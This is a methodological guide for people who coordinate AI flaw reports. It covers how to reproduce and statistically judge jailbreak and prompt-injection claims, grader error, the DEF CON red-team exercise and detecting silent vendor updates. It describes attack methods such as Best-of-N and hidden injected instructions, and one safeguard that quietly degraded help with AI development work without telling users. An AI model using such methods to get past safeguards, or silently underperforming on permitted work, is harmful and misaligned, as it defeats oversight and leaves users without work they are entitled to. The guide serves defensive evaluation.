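- The system instructions usually differ between a vendor's chat app, its API and another company's product built on the same model.
- A chat app may add facts that it has stored from a user's past conversations. Two people who type the same words then send the model different text.
- Earlier turns in a conversation count as part of the prompt. Some jailbreaks build up over many messages, and the final message may do nothing by itself.
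- A model with tools can search the web or open files. The search may return different pages the next day, and the flaw may depend on text in one of them.
- Some accounts have special permissions. Anthropic lets people who do defensive security work apply for a verification programme that covers Opus models, so an approved analyst may run into fewer blocks than the reporter did.
- The same model may run in different places. AWS offers to keep a request within one region or to send it anywhere in the world, and a different data centre may use different hardware.
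- The company that sells the access can matter as well. Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier on its own services on 6 August 2026, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow, so the same model name could for a while come with different safeguards.

Safety classifiers can react to any of this added material. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that Fable 5's classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, search results and files, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

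A block can also change which model answers. Suppose a reporter finds, through the API, an innocent-looking prompt that gets Fable 5 to help with a cyberattack. An analyst selects Fable 5 in Anthropic's chat app, uploads the report for reference and enters the prompt. Because the report describes an attack, the classifier blocks the request, and the app reruns it on Opus 4.8 and keeps the conversation on that model. If the analyst tries the prompt nineteen more times in the same conversation, all twenty responses will come from Opus 4.8.

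If the weaker Opus 4.8 fails at the task, the coordinator would wrongly tell the reporter that the flaw does not reproduce. If it complies, the coordinator would confirm a flaw in Fable 5 based on another model's answer. The app shows a notice and labels each answer with the model that wrote it, which a careful person would probably see, but a script that saves only the text of the answers would lose that information.

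*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, and that Opus 4.8 took over, sometimes partway through. The pass rate was 22.8 percent on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6 percent on tasks handed to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic has since started sending blocked biology and chemistry requests to Opus 5, while requests about offensive cybersecurity still go to Opus 4.8. It does not publish each model's routing for API users who accept its default choice of substitute. Willison reported that one safeguard made Fable 5 less effective at helping with some work on developing advanced AI models without telling the user, and that Anthropic apologised and made these cases visible after an outcry.

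Some testing software, such as Inspect from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), records both the model that the tester requested and the one that answered. But UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes two ways the results can still mislead. Inspect can arrange for a substitute model only through Anthropic's own API, so the same test on Amazon's or Google's service will end in a refusal instead. And with the usual settings, a refusal typically scores zero, which looks like an ordinary failure. If the test is meant to show that a model can do something dangerous, a zero caused by a classifier doesn't measure the model's ability. An analyst can avoid this by setting Inspect to report every refusal as an error.

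### What a report must record

A second party can repeat a test only if the reporter has written down the conditions. The example below is an imaginary report of a jailbreak for Fable 5, tested in 20 trials through the API.

| What to record | Example entry | Can an outsider see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, including any system instructions the reporter wrote | Attached as an unedited text file | Yes |
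| Earlier turns | None; every trial started a new conversation | Yes |
| Memory, files, tools and retrieved pages | None in use | Partly. A chat app may not show all the text it adds. |
| Vendor's own system instructions | None known | Often not, though Anthropic publishes some of its own |
| Model requested and model that answered | Fable 5 for both in all 20 responses; no substitute model set up | Yes, in the full API response |
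| Seller and region | Anthropic's own API, from the Netherlands | The seller, yes. The data centre, usually not. |
| Account type | Ordinary paid account with no special approval | Yes, apart from any restrictions the vendor keeps to itself |
| Temperature, effort and output limit | Temperature unset; effort high; 4,000 tokens | Yes, but an intermediary may ignore the settings |
| Time and identification number of each response | 12 November 2026, 14:05 to 14:40 UTC; numbers attached | Yes |
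| Every outcome, with the raw output | 6 showed the flaw, 11 were refusals by the model, 3 were classifier blocks | Yes |
| Grading rule | Counts only if the output completes the forbidden task | Yes |
| Version and settings of the safety classifiers | Unknown | No |
| Batch size, hardware and numerical precision | Unknown | No, unless the tester runs an open-weight model |

A reporter should write "unknown" for any condition they cannot see, so that nobody mistakes a gap for a default setting. The vendor may be able to fill in some of the gaps from its records if the coordinator sends it the identification numbers and times.

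If the analyst matches every visible condition and still gets only refusals, the easiest next step is to ask the reporter to try again on the same day. If the reporter still succeeds regularly, some condition probably differs between the two set-ups, and the analyst can look for it by changing one condition at a time. If the reporter now fails too, either something has changed on the vendor's side or the flaw was always rarer than it appeared in the first trials.

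## How many trials confirm or refute a report

An analyst who copies the reporter's set-up and gets only refusals needs to know how strongly they count against the report. Let p be the success rate, the probability that any one trial shows the flaw. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the probabilities for the others, the probability that all n trials fail to show the flaw is (1 − p)^n.

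An analyst who tries ten times to reproduce a flaw that appears in 5% of answers has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of never seeing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the analyst needs 59 trials, and this number grows quickly as the flaw gets rarer.

| Success rate | Chance that ten trials all fail | Trials for a 95% chance of at least one success | Trials for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
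| 50% | 0.1% | 5 | 7 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 | 21 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

One successful trial, run on the right model and graded correctly, proves that the model can produce the reported behaviour, but no number of failed trials proves that it can't.

### What a run of failures rules out

Failed trials can still set an upper limit on the success rate. If each trial succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a limit of p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n once n is above about 30. At 95% confidence, 20 failures in a row rule out success rates above 14%, 100 rule out rates above 3%, and 300 rule out rates above 1%.

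The number of trials needed to refute a report therefore depends on what the reporter claimed. Nine straight failures are enough to refute a claim that a prompt works 30% of the time, because such a prompt would fail nine times in a row only about 4% of the time (0.7^9). No number of failures can refute a claim that it "sometimes" works. In that case, the coordinator can ask the reporter how many attempts succeeded out of how many, or choose the lowest success rate that would still matter and run enough trials to rule it out.

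When some trials succeed, similar reasoning gives a confidence interval, which is a range of success rates consistent with the result. Over many uses, a method for calculating 95% intervals should produce ranges that contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. The imaginary reporter in the last section saw the flaw in 6 of 20 trials, or 30%, which gives a 95% interval from about 12% to 54%. With 60 successes in 200 trials, the interval would run from about 24% to 37%. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many trials.

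Suppose the analyst repeats that reporter's test and gets 0 successes out of 20. If both had the same underlying success rate, all six successes would fall in the reporter's 20 trials only about 1% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. If the reporter had seen only two successes, both would fall in the reporter's trials 24% of the time, and the analyst should run more trials before looking for a cause.

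Fixing the number of trials in advance also helps. An analyst who stops at the first success, say on the fourth trial, has confirmed that the flaw exists, but a success rate estimated this way (here, one in four) tends to be too high.

### Trials that are not independent

All of this assumes that each trial is a separate chance for the flaw to appear. Twenty runs with the same fixed seed may only repeat one result, and twenty attempts in one conversation are not fully separate because they share earlier messages.

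Hidden conditions can cause larger errors. Suppose a vendor is testing two configurations and assigns half of its accounts to each. The flaw appears in 10% of trials under the first and never under the second, so the average is 5%. An analyst who runs 59 trials from a single account expects a 5% chance of missing the flaw, but the actual chance is about 50%. Another thousand trials from the same account would hardly help, but a few from other accounts might.

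If trials come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of r, then n trials give only as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.1, a hundred trials in five sessions of twenty give as much information as about 34 independent trials. The analyst rarely knows r, but if the success rate varies between sessions much more than chance would explain, r isn't zero. Spreading trials over several days and accounts is an easy precaution.

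A hundred trials of one prompt show very well how the model responds to that prompt, but they provide little evidence about a report that the model mishandles a whole subject. Testing such a report requires many different prompts.

### Selective reporting

If a prompt works 0.5% of the time, a reporter who tries it 500 times has a 92% chance of at least one success. A screenshot of that success may be genuine, but without the number of attempts, nobody can distinguish it from the output of a prompt that works every time. An analyst who tries the same prompt 20 times has a 90% chance of seeing no successes.

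Reporters who do count can mislead themselves too. If a reporter tries 20 prompts 20 times each, and every prompt works 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance that at least one will succeed five times or more and so appear to work at least 25% of the time. The reporter naturally submits that prompt. When the coordinator retests it, the rate drops back towards 10%, which could easily look as if the vendor had quietly made a partial fix.

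The coordinator should therefore also ask about the prompts that the reporter gave up on. It should estimate the success rate only from its own fresh trials, because nobody picked those for their results.

### Why a low success rate can still matter

At p = 1%, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Such a low rate is not much of an obstacle to an attacker who has a script and can recognise a useful answer. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs contests in attacking AI models, counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts (about 3.4%) on 22 models during a month-long challenge with UK AISI. The attempts were all different, so this isn't the success rate of any one prompt, but it gives an idea of what a persistent crowd can achieve.

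The chance of seeing a bad output grows with ordinary use in the same way. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that a test set has hundreds or thousands of prompts, while a popular model answers billions a day. If each prompt has its own probability of producing the bad behaviour, the chance of at least one bad output is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and a few unusually risky prompts often account for most of it. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, measured these probabilities on a small set of prompts and extrapolated from the ten highest to predict the highest probabilities in a much larger set.

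In one study that used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value, which is a wide margin. Most of the experiments also read probabilities directly from the model, while an outsider would often have to estimate them by running each prompt many times. Still, the results give a coordinator good reason not to treat a small test that finds no flaw as evidence that the public will never see one.

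### When the grader is wrong

A person can read 20 outputs, but after 3,000 trials most teams will want a model to do the grading. Suppose the flaw appears in 1% of outputs, and the grader catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. In 10,000 outputs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output shows the flaw | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Output is harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
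| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 288 flagged outputs, or 31%, are real. There are so many harmless outputs that even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than real ones, and the analyst would report a success rate of 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. Even if the model had no flaw, 59 trials would produce at least one flag 70% of the time. A flagged output therefore can't confirm a report until a person has read it.

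*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to correct a biased rate with a sample labelled by the grader and by people. The simplest correction subtracts the false-alarm rate from the flagged share, then divides the result by the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. Here that gives (2.88 − 2) / (90 − 2) = 1%, which is the true rate.

When a flaw is rare, correcting its measured success rate requires a very accurate estimate of the grader's false-alarm rate. If the grader had flagged 4 of 200 outputs that people had judged harmless, the estimate would be 2%, but the interval would run from about 0.5% to 5%. A false-alarm rate above 2.88% makes the corrected success rate negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore asks evaluators to publish the grader's error rates with intervals, along with the size of the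 labelled sample. A coordinator would probably find it easier to have someone read all 288 flagged outputs and a random sample of the rest.

Real graders can be much less accurate than the one in this example, and they err in both directions. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguards for models that process speech, compared a grader with human labels on 500 outputs. The grader missed 3 of 186 unsafe outputs and flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then explained the danger or suggested something legal. With these error rates and a flaw that appears 1% of the time, about 7% of flagged outputs would actually show the flaw.

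*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) found the opposite error. Eight graders received the same 900 responses and the same instructions, but the share they labelled as compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. The three smallest graders labelled the fewest responses as compliant. They tended to label a harmful answer as "evasive" if the jailbreak had presented it as fiction or history, apparently because the instructions mentioned fiction and educational overviews as signs of evasion.

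On a second set of 900 responses, one of these graders, Llama 3.1 8B, found no compliant answers. It still agreed with the study's reference grader on 78% of the responses, because most were refusals, which both graders could recognise. A coordinator who chose it for that high agreement would have concluded that none of the jailbreaks worked. Bin Safi did not establish a correct label for every response, but people who read samples from the two sets put compliance at 27% and 28%, well above even the reference grader's figure. A coordinator can catch this failure for free by printing how many outputs received each label. Hundreds of "evasive" labels and no "comply" labels would be a reason to read the responses.

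Graders did worst in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four of them with 6,642 human labels of responses to attacks. On average they did little better than chance. However, people labelled only outputs that another grader had already flagged. This excluded the plain refusals that are easy to grade, so the result doesn't apply to an ordinary mix of outputs. The paper's count also implies that people judged 22% of these outputs harmful, but its text gives 78%. The lower figure fits better with the paper's statement that the mildest ratings were the most common.

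Its finding about repeated attempts is more useful to a coordinator. An attack called Best-of-N tries many variations of a prompt, up to 10,000 in this study, and keeps the output that a grader rates most harmful. In one comparison it looked like the most successful attack, but it came last after a correction for false alarms, because many of the outputs it kept were ones the grader had wrongly rated as harmful. Using several graders didn't solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them made the same mistake.

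Other checks of automated graders are more reassuring. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people judged 136 of 300 responses unsafe and GPT-4o judged 150 unsafe. But two totals can be close even if the grader is wrong about many individual responses, and a coordinator often has only a few responses that matter. Because results vary this much, the coordinator should test its grader on outputs from the case at hand instead of relying on a published accuracy figure.

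Human annotators also need a written rule. Two annotators in Bin Safi's study labelled the same responses and agreed on 85% in one set and 79% in the other. One disputed kind of response explained how to protect card data when the user had asked how to steal it. Classing such responses as evasive instead of refusals raised the share of non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points. The coordinator should settle such questions before it sees the results.

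### The DEF CON exercise of 2024

In August 2024, organisers at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas asked reporters for statistical evidence. Their event, Generative Red Team 2, was a trial run of the disclosure process that Cattell and colleagues had proposed. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes it from the judges' side. Reporters tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with a safety classifier called WildGuard. They had to show that the model fell short of its model card, which the organisers had deliberately filled with claims the model could not meet.

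Staff from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes acted as the vendor and judged the reports. Reporters could appeal to the organisers. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

The judges graded each report on three points from the *Rubric* of AI Village, the group that hosted the event. They asked whether the behaviour violated the card, whether it fitted the published tests of the model, and whether the evidence was sound. To judge the evidence, they asked how the reporter had chosen the prompts, what the reporter had done to them and how many there were.

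Most early reports contained a single prompt that had worked. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains why this didn't impress the judges: if a model behaves properly 99% of the time, finding a failure takes about 100 guesses on average. The judges raised the main bounty tenfold, to $500, for evidence that justified changing the card, and added a $50 bounty for a single valid prompt. Participants then began to mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each, and by the end of the first day the judges had excluded jailbreaks from that bounty.

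Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), won the prize for the best single report. As CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* recounts, Shea-Blymyer asked OLMo to summarise laws that didn't exist, and it made them up. The first version of the report had eight such prompts with detailed success rates. The judges asked for 20 different prompts, and Shea-Blymyer wrote 12 more. The model card then gained a warning about professional advice.

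Shea-Blymyer still had doubts about the numbers, though. According to the card, OLMo would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups. If it refused only 90% of those about left-handed people, should the card change? The answer depends partly on the sample size. A model that refuses exactly 95% will fail two or more questions out of 20 about 26% of the time, but ten or more out of 100 only 3% of the time. If a reporter asks that model 100 questions about each of 20 groups, there is a 44% chance that at least one group will show ten or more failures by luck, so the judges would need to know about the other 19 groups.

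The event's software made this kind of selection hard to hide, because it recorded every prompt and output. Spot checks exposed several reports whose data did not support their arguments. Other parts of the process worked less well:

- Judging each report was like a small peer review. The panel had to work in stages and sent most reports back at the first one.
- Reporters had no tool for labelling outputs as safe or unsafe, so they described their grading in free text. The automatic scores confused people more than they helped.
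- The judges struggled to grade Japanese and Korean outputs, and on the second day they accepted only reports in English. Shea-Blymyer's first successful jailbreak had depended on switching languages.
- When WildGuard flagged something, the system only asked OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, where a stricter set-up would have guaranteed a refusal. This made jailbreaks easier, and neither the reporters nor, at first, the judges knew about it.

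Many participants had never had to build a statistical case, and they learned how largely by talking to the judges. One security engineer objected when the panel rejected his single prompts, but after several conversations he produced broader evidence and earned $2,350 in all. A coordinator that handles reports by email would find it harder to teach reporters this way. The paper's account also comes mainly from people who ran or judged the event, and the "vendor", the Allen Institute, had strong reasons to cooperate, since it had volunteered OLMo, an unusually open model.

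*Generative Red Team 3*, AI Village's announcement of a third event, explains that the second event had assumed the evaluations behind the model card were accurate, and that faulty evaluations could give false assurance. The new event would pay people for finding errors in evaluations. It would also address the difficulty vendors had using the earlier findings at scale.

### Whether to require a minimum success rate

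Cattell and colleagues argued before the event that a report about a machine-learning model must meet a threshold of statistical validity, since a handful of bad outputs may be within the normal error rate. A reporter with an agenda can also pick examples that look damning but are weak evidence. Under their process, the vendor could reject a report on statistical grounds or ask for more data.

They also saw that this could let a vendor reject a valid report with statistics that nobody else can check, so their independent panel could ask the vendor for the data behind a rejection. They didn't give a number for the threshold, and would accept a report with a single sample. In AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, Cattell admits that the paper left out the process's drawbacks, mostly because nobody had tried it yet.

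Some vendors set a minimum success rate. When OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March, it required third-party prompt injection attacks to work at least 50% of the time. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in text that a user's AI agent will read, such as a web page. The rule doesn't cover jailbreaks, which the programme excludes.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls OpenAI's rule "far too high of a burden". Its example is a terrorist group that needs a jailbreak to work only once to get help with a weapon. OpenAI's rule doesn't cover that case, but the point also applies to prompt injection. An attacker who plants the same text where a thousand agents will read it may be satisfied with a 1% success rate. The post also quotes the programme's terms as saying that OpenAI accepts less reliable attacks if the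 impact is high and the reporter can show that the result was not a "one-off fluke".

A 50% rule is also hard to apply with few trials, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many to run. In ten trials, an attack with a true success rate of 50% has a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times and failing the test, while an attack with a true rate of 40% has a 37% chance of passing. A reporter would need at least nine successes in ten trials to be 95% confident that the true rate is above 50%.

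The objection is a convincing argument against requiring a minimum success rate, but a much weaker one against requiring a minimum standard of evidence. Three successes in 1,000 trials, each confirmed by a person who read the output, are solid evidence of a flaw with a success rate between 0.06% and 0.9%. Whether the flaw is worth fixing depends on the harm. It certainly is if the model gives working instructions for a weapon, but probably isn't if the model makes a rude remark.

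The reporter does not have to run all the trials. A coordinator can accept one prompt, one saved output and an honest count of attempts, then run the remaining trials itself if it has the access and the money. If they all fail, it should publish the numbers rather than write "We could not reproduce this", which sounds like a rejection. A statement such as "0 of 300 trials succeeded on 12 and 13 November, which rules out a success rate above 1% under these conditions" gives the reporter, the vendor and the public something they can check.

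## Silent updates between the report and the test

The result "0 of 300 trials on 12 and 13 November" applies to the model as its vendor ran it on those two days. If the reporter saw the flaw in October, the vendor may have changed something since then without telling outsiders. After such a silent update, a careful test can contradict an accurate report.

### What a vendor can change

Several parts of a hosted model can change while its name stays the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of most of these changes.

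- Weights: a company can train the model further, compress it to save money or swap it for another. In January 2026 Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, began answering requests for one Mistral model with a different one twice its size. It recorded the switch in its public changelog.
- System instructions: three times in 2025, the chatbot Grok ran on X with altered instructions. The explanations were rogue employees and a bad update.
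- Safety classifiers: a vendor can retrain these or make them stricter without touching the model, as Anthropic did when it updated Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026.
- Routing: this determines which server or model handles a request. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025, including routing errors, affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak, and weeks passed before anyone detected them.
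- Serving software: this prepares the input and runs the calculations. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the company fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. Their names stayed the same.

### Moving names and snapshots

An API user names a model in every request. Some of these names are moving names, which the vendor can point to a new model at any time. OpenAI pointed "chat-latest" to a new model four times between June and November 2026. Google Cloud's *model versions* describes a similar alias that always leads to the latest stable Gemini model. A snapshot is a version with its own name that the vendor intends to leave unchanged.

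It can be hard to tell whether a model name is a moving name or a snapshot. At Anthropic, "claude-sonnet-4-5" was a moving name, and the name of the snapshot behind it ended in a date. But "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its names with that generation. A coordinator should therefore check the name in the vendor's documentation before assuming that the reporter tested the same version it did.

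Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the company "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". An updated model gets a new ID. But this promise doesn't cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the software that selects each word, and Anthropic doesn't promise to announce changes to them. It tells users that such a change is the most likely cause if a stable model starts behaving differently. This is a large exception for jailbreak reports, because the snapshot preserves the model's own training to refuse, but the classifier in front of it may change every month.

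Two studies ran into this problem. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used a single Claude snapshot throughout and still found that one of its measures had halved while a closely related one had not changed. An overall score could have hidden the change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated snapshot of GPT-4o as an evaluator. An effect that appeared in all eight runs in May 2026 was absent from all eight in June. The paper calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation, but the researchers inferred this by ruling out differences in their own test, and a change in the serving software could presumably have caused the same result.

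Vendors also retire snapshots, after which nobody outside the company can test them. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give only about two weeks for previews. It can also retire models faster for safety or compliance reasons, which might include a serious flaw. In practice, it gave three months' notice for two GPT-4o snapshots that will shut down on 14 January 2027.

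The notice period may have started before the report arrived. Anthropic announced on 23 November 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. A coordinator that receives a report about this model on 15 December will have 38 days to test it, which is less than CERT/CC's usual 45-day embargo. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they run, so the coordinator should check whether either will keep the model longer. Anthropic preserves the weights of retired models but acknowledges that researchers lose access to the models.

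### The ChatGPT measurements of 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known evidence of changing behaviour, though it is now mostly of historical interest. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent, while GPT-3.5 got much better at it.

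*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that these figures compare two explicitly different versions of GPT-4. They therefore show how much a model can change between versions, but they don't prove that OpenAI silently updated a snapshot or quietly made GPT-4 worse.

The fall doesn't show that GPT-4 had lost an ability either. Chen and colleagues attribute part of it to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. A model that always gave the same answer would also score about 50 percent if half the numbers were prime, so a change in how a model answers could look like a loss of ability. Similarly, a coordinator could wrongly conclude that a flaw is gone if an updated model still gives harmful answers but in a format that the grader doesn't recognise.

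### Detecting a change from outside

An outsider who has saved some of a model's earlier answers can test whether it has changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced a method that compares two batches of answers to the same prompts. The batches can come from one API on two dates, or from an API and a trusted copy of the model. In the main experiments, the test worked roughly like this:

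1. Take 25 short extracts from Wikipedia and ask the model to continue each one.
2. Collect about ten continuations of each extract for each batch, with up to 50 tokens in each continuation.
3. Take pairs of continuations of the same extract and count the positions where both have the same token.
4. Calculate D = A + B − 2C, where A is the average count for pairs within the first batch, B is the average within the second, and C is the average for pairs with one member from each. If the model hasn't changed, the three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero.
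5. Shuffle the continuations between the batches many times and recalculate D. If the real D is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled values, report a change.

The last step limits false alarms to about 5 percent. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used the method to compare 31 commercial endpoints (each one model as served by one company) with the Llama weights Meta had published, and found that 11 differed.

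Later methods detect smaller changes for less money. The 2025 method of Chauvin and colleagues sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token. It compares the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some APIs report, rather than the token returned. In just over four months of hourly checks on 189 endpoints, the researchers found 37 suspected changes, none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. They asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two said they couldn't share details, so outsiders don't know what changed or whether all the suspected changes were real.

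Only 23 percent of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter reported token probabilities, but their 2026 method needs only text. It looks for prompts where two possible first tokens are nearly tied at temperature 0, so that a tiny change to the model breaks the tie. In 23 days of daily checks, they found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints, including Together AI's switch of Mistral models.

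Some methods instead check whether a company is serving the model it advertises. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, is designed to catch a company that secretly sends only some requests to a cheaper model. It runs the advertised model locally, measures how surprising each answer would be from that model, and counts the answers that remain too surprising after adjusting for temperature. It therefore needs the model's weights, as does the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). *KBF* (2026) doesn't need the weights, and compares a reseller's model with the vendor's official API by testing the limits of what each model knows.

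| Method | What the tester needs | Reported accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Earlier answers or a trusted copy | Median detection rate of 77% for changes such as compression, with 5% false alarms | Under $1 per audit |
| Token probabilities (2025) | An API that reports probabilities | 0.92 on small changes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect | $0.14 a year for hourly checks |
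| Tied first tokens (2026) | Temperature 0 and a visible first token | 0.90 on a similar set of small changes | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |
| *API-TAIL* | The advertised model's weights | Detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with at most 6.9% false alarms | Under $0.16 per audit, plus a few minutes on a GPU |
| *KBF* | The vendor's official API for comparison | Caught all 155 swaps and raised no false alarm in 16 controls | Not comparable |

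The figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Model equality testing scored only 0.67 on the small changes used to assess the 2025 method. *KBF* raised no false alarms on 16 controls, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 17 percent.

The two cheapest methods don't work on some of the newest closed models. Users can't get probabilities from GPT-6 Astra or change its temperature, and they can't change the temperature on recent Claude models. Model equality testing uses ordinary answers, so a coordinator can still run it on these models, although it may have to pay for the reasoning before each answer. The coordinator should collect the first batch of answers on the day the report arrives, because it can't collect them from the original version after the model changes.

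A test on Wikipedia extracts can miss the change that matters most to a jailbreak report. A new classifier that blocks only dangerous requests would not change any of the 250 continuations. The saved batch should therefore also include requests that the model normally refuses and some that resemble the reported prompt. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used model equality testing on resellers, warns that a pass applies only to the samples tested.

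Alarms can also mislead. A coordinator that runs a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate every day for 45 days has a 90 percent chance of at least one false alarm. A real alarm may also have an innocent cause. The method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different model 78 percent of the time and a small temperature change only 8 percent of the time, but it also flagged 61 percent of changes in the same model's reasoning effort. When a hosted model changes, outsiders usually can't tell whether the weights or the software around them caused the change. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) concludes that separating the two requires fixed copies of open-weight models.

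### Five explanations for a failed reproduction

If the coordinator's trials all fail, a silent update is only one possible reason.

| Explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The flaw never existed | The vendor has complete records but no matching response, or a person who rereads the raw output finds no flaw in it. |
| The coordinator ran too few trials | The reporter's success rate is low enough to make a run of failures unsurprising, and further trials succeed. |
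| The conditions differed | The reporter still succeeds on the day the coordinator fails, and the coordinator succeeds after copying the reporter's full request. |
| The vendor changed the model for another reason | Answers to unrelated prompts changed too, or the vendor announced an update. |
| The vendor quietly fixed the flaw | The success rate fell soon after the vendor learned of the report, while answers to unrelated prompts stayed the same. |

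The easiest checks are to read the reporter's raw output again and run more trials. A same-day retest by the reporter can then help show whether conditions differed.

Many open models receive the current date in hidden text before the user's prompt, so their input changes every day even if nobody edits it. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, took 786 jailbreak prompts that had worked on a small Llama model with the date set to 26 April 2026. When they ran the prompts again with that date, they got exactly the same 786 responses. With each of eight other dates between 2024 and 2026, 15 to 32 percent of the jailbreaks failed. More than half failed on at least one of the eight dates, but only 2.5 percent failed on all of them.

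Some decline was likely because the researchers had chosen prompts that worked on one date, much as reporters submit prompts that worked for them. If the coordinator can choose the date, it should use the reporter's date. Otherwise, it can run trials on several days so that the results don't all depend on one date.

Distinguishing a quiet fix from an unrelated update is harder. A vendor may include the fix in a general update, which would also change the answers to other prompts, or an unrelated update may follow the report by a few days. The way the test fails can help. If the model used to answer and the API now returns a classifier block, the vendor has probably changed the classifier, although this doesn't show why.

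Dated trials can help reveal silent updates. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models on the same prediction task for 18 months and matched a sudden jump in errors to an endpoint change on 20 November 2024. A coordinator can keep a similar, smaller record by testing the report before contacting the vendor and again afterwards. If the reporter told the vendor first, the only results from before the vendor knew may be the reporter's own.

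### Comparing results before and after

Suppose a coordinator receives a jailbreak, tries it 40 times on 2 November and succeeds six times. It tells the vendor the next day. On 20 November it runs another 40 trials under the same conditions, and all of them fail.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of such a split if the success rate hasn't changed. In that case, the six successes could have fallen anywhere among the 80 trials with equal probability. The chance that all six would fall in the first 40 is

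(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36 × 35) / (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76 × 75) ≈ 0.013.

This test is one-sided, meaning it looks only for a fall in the success rate. A probability of 1.3 percent makes luck a poor explanation and suggests that something changed. It does not mean there is a 98.7 percent chance of a silent update, since a difference in conditions could produce the same numbers.

If only two of the first 40 trials had succeeded, the probability would be (40 × 39) / (80 × 79), or about 0.25. Luck alone would produce this pattern in about one comparison out of four, so the coordinator would have no good evidence of a change. With 40 trials on each date and no successes on the second, the first date needs at least five successes to bring the probability below 0.05. If the first date had only two successes in 40 trials, the second would need 138 trials, all failures, to reach that threshold.

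The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that nobody selected the first 40 for their results, so it suits the coordinator's own trials better than a reporter's. The coordinator should also run a set of unrelated prompts on both dates. If those answers also changed, the vendor probably made a general update. If only the jailbreak stopped working, a targeted fix is more likely.

### Why a change is not proof of a fix

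Even if the vendor did change something between 2 and 20 November, forty failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to 7 percent, which could be enough for a patient attacker. The vendor may also have blocked the wording of the reported prompt without fixing the underlying weakness. Or it may have made an unrelated change that happens to suppress the flaw, and the next update could bring the flaw back.

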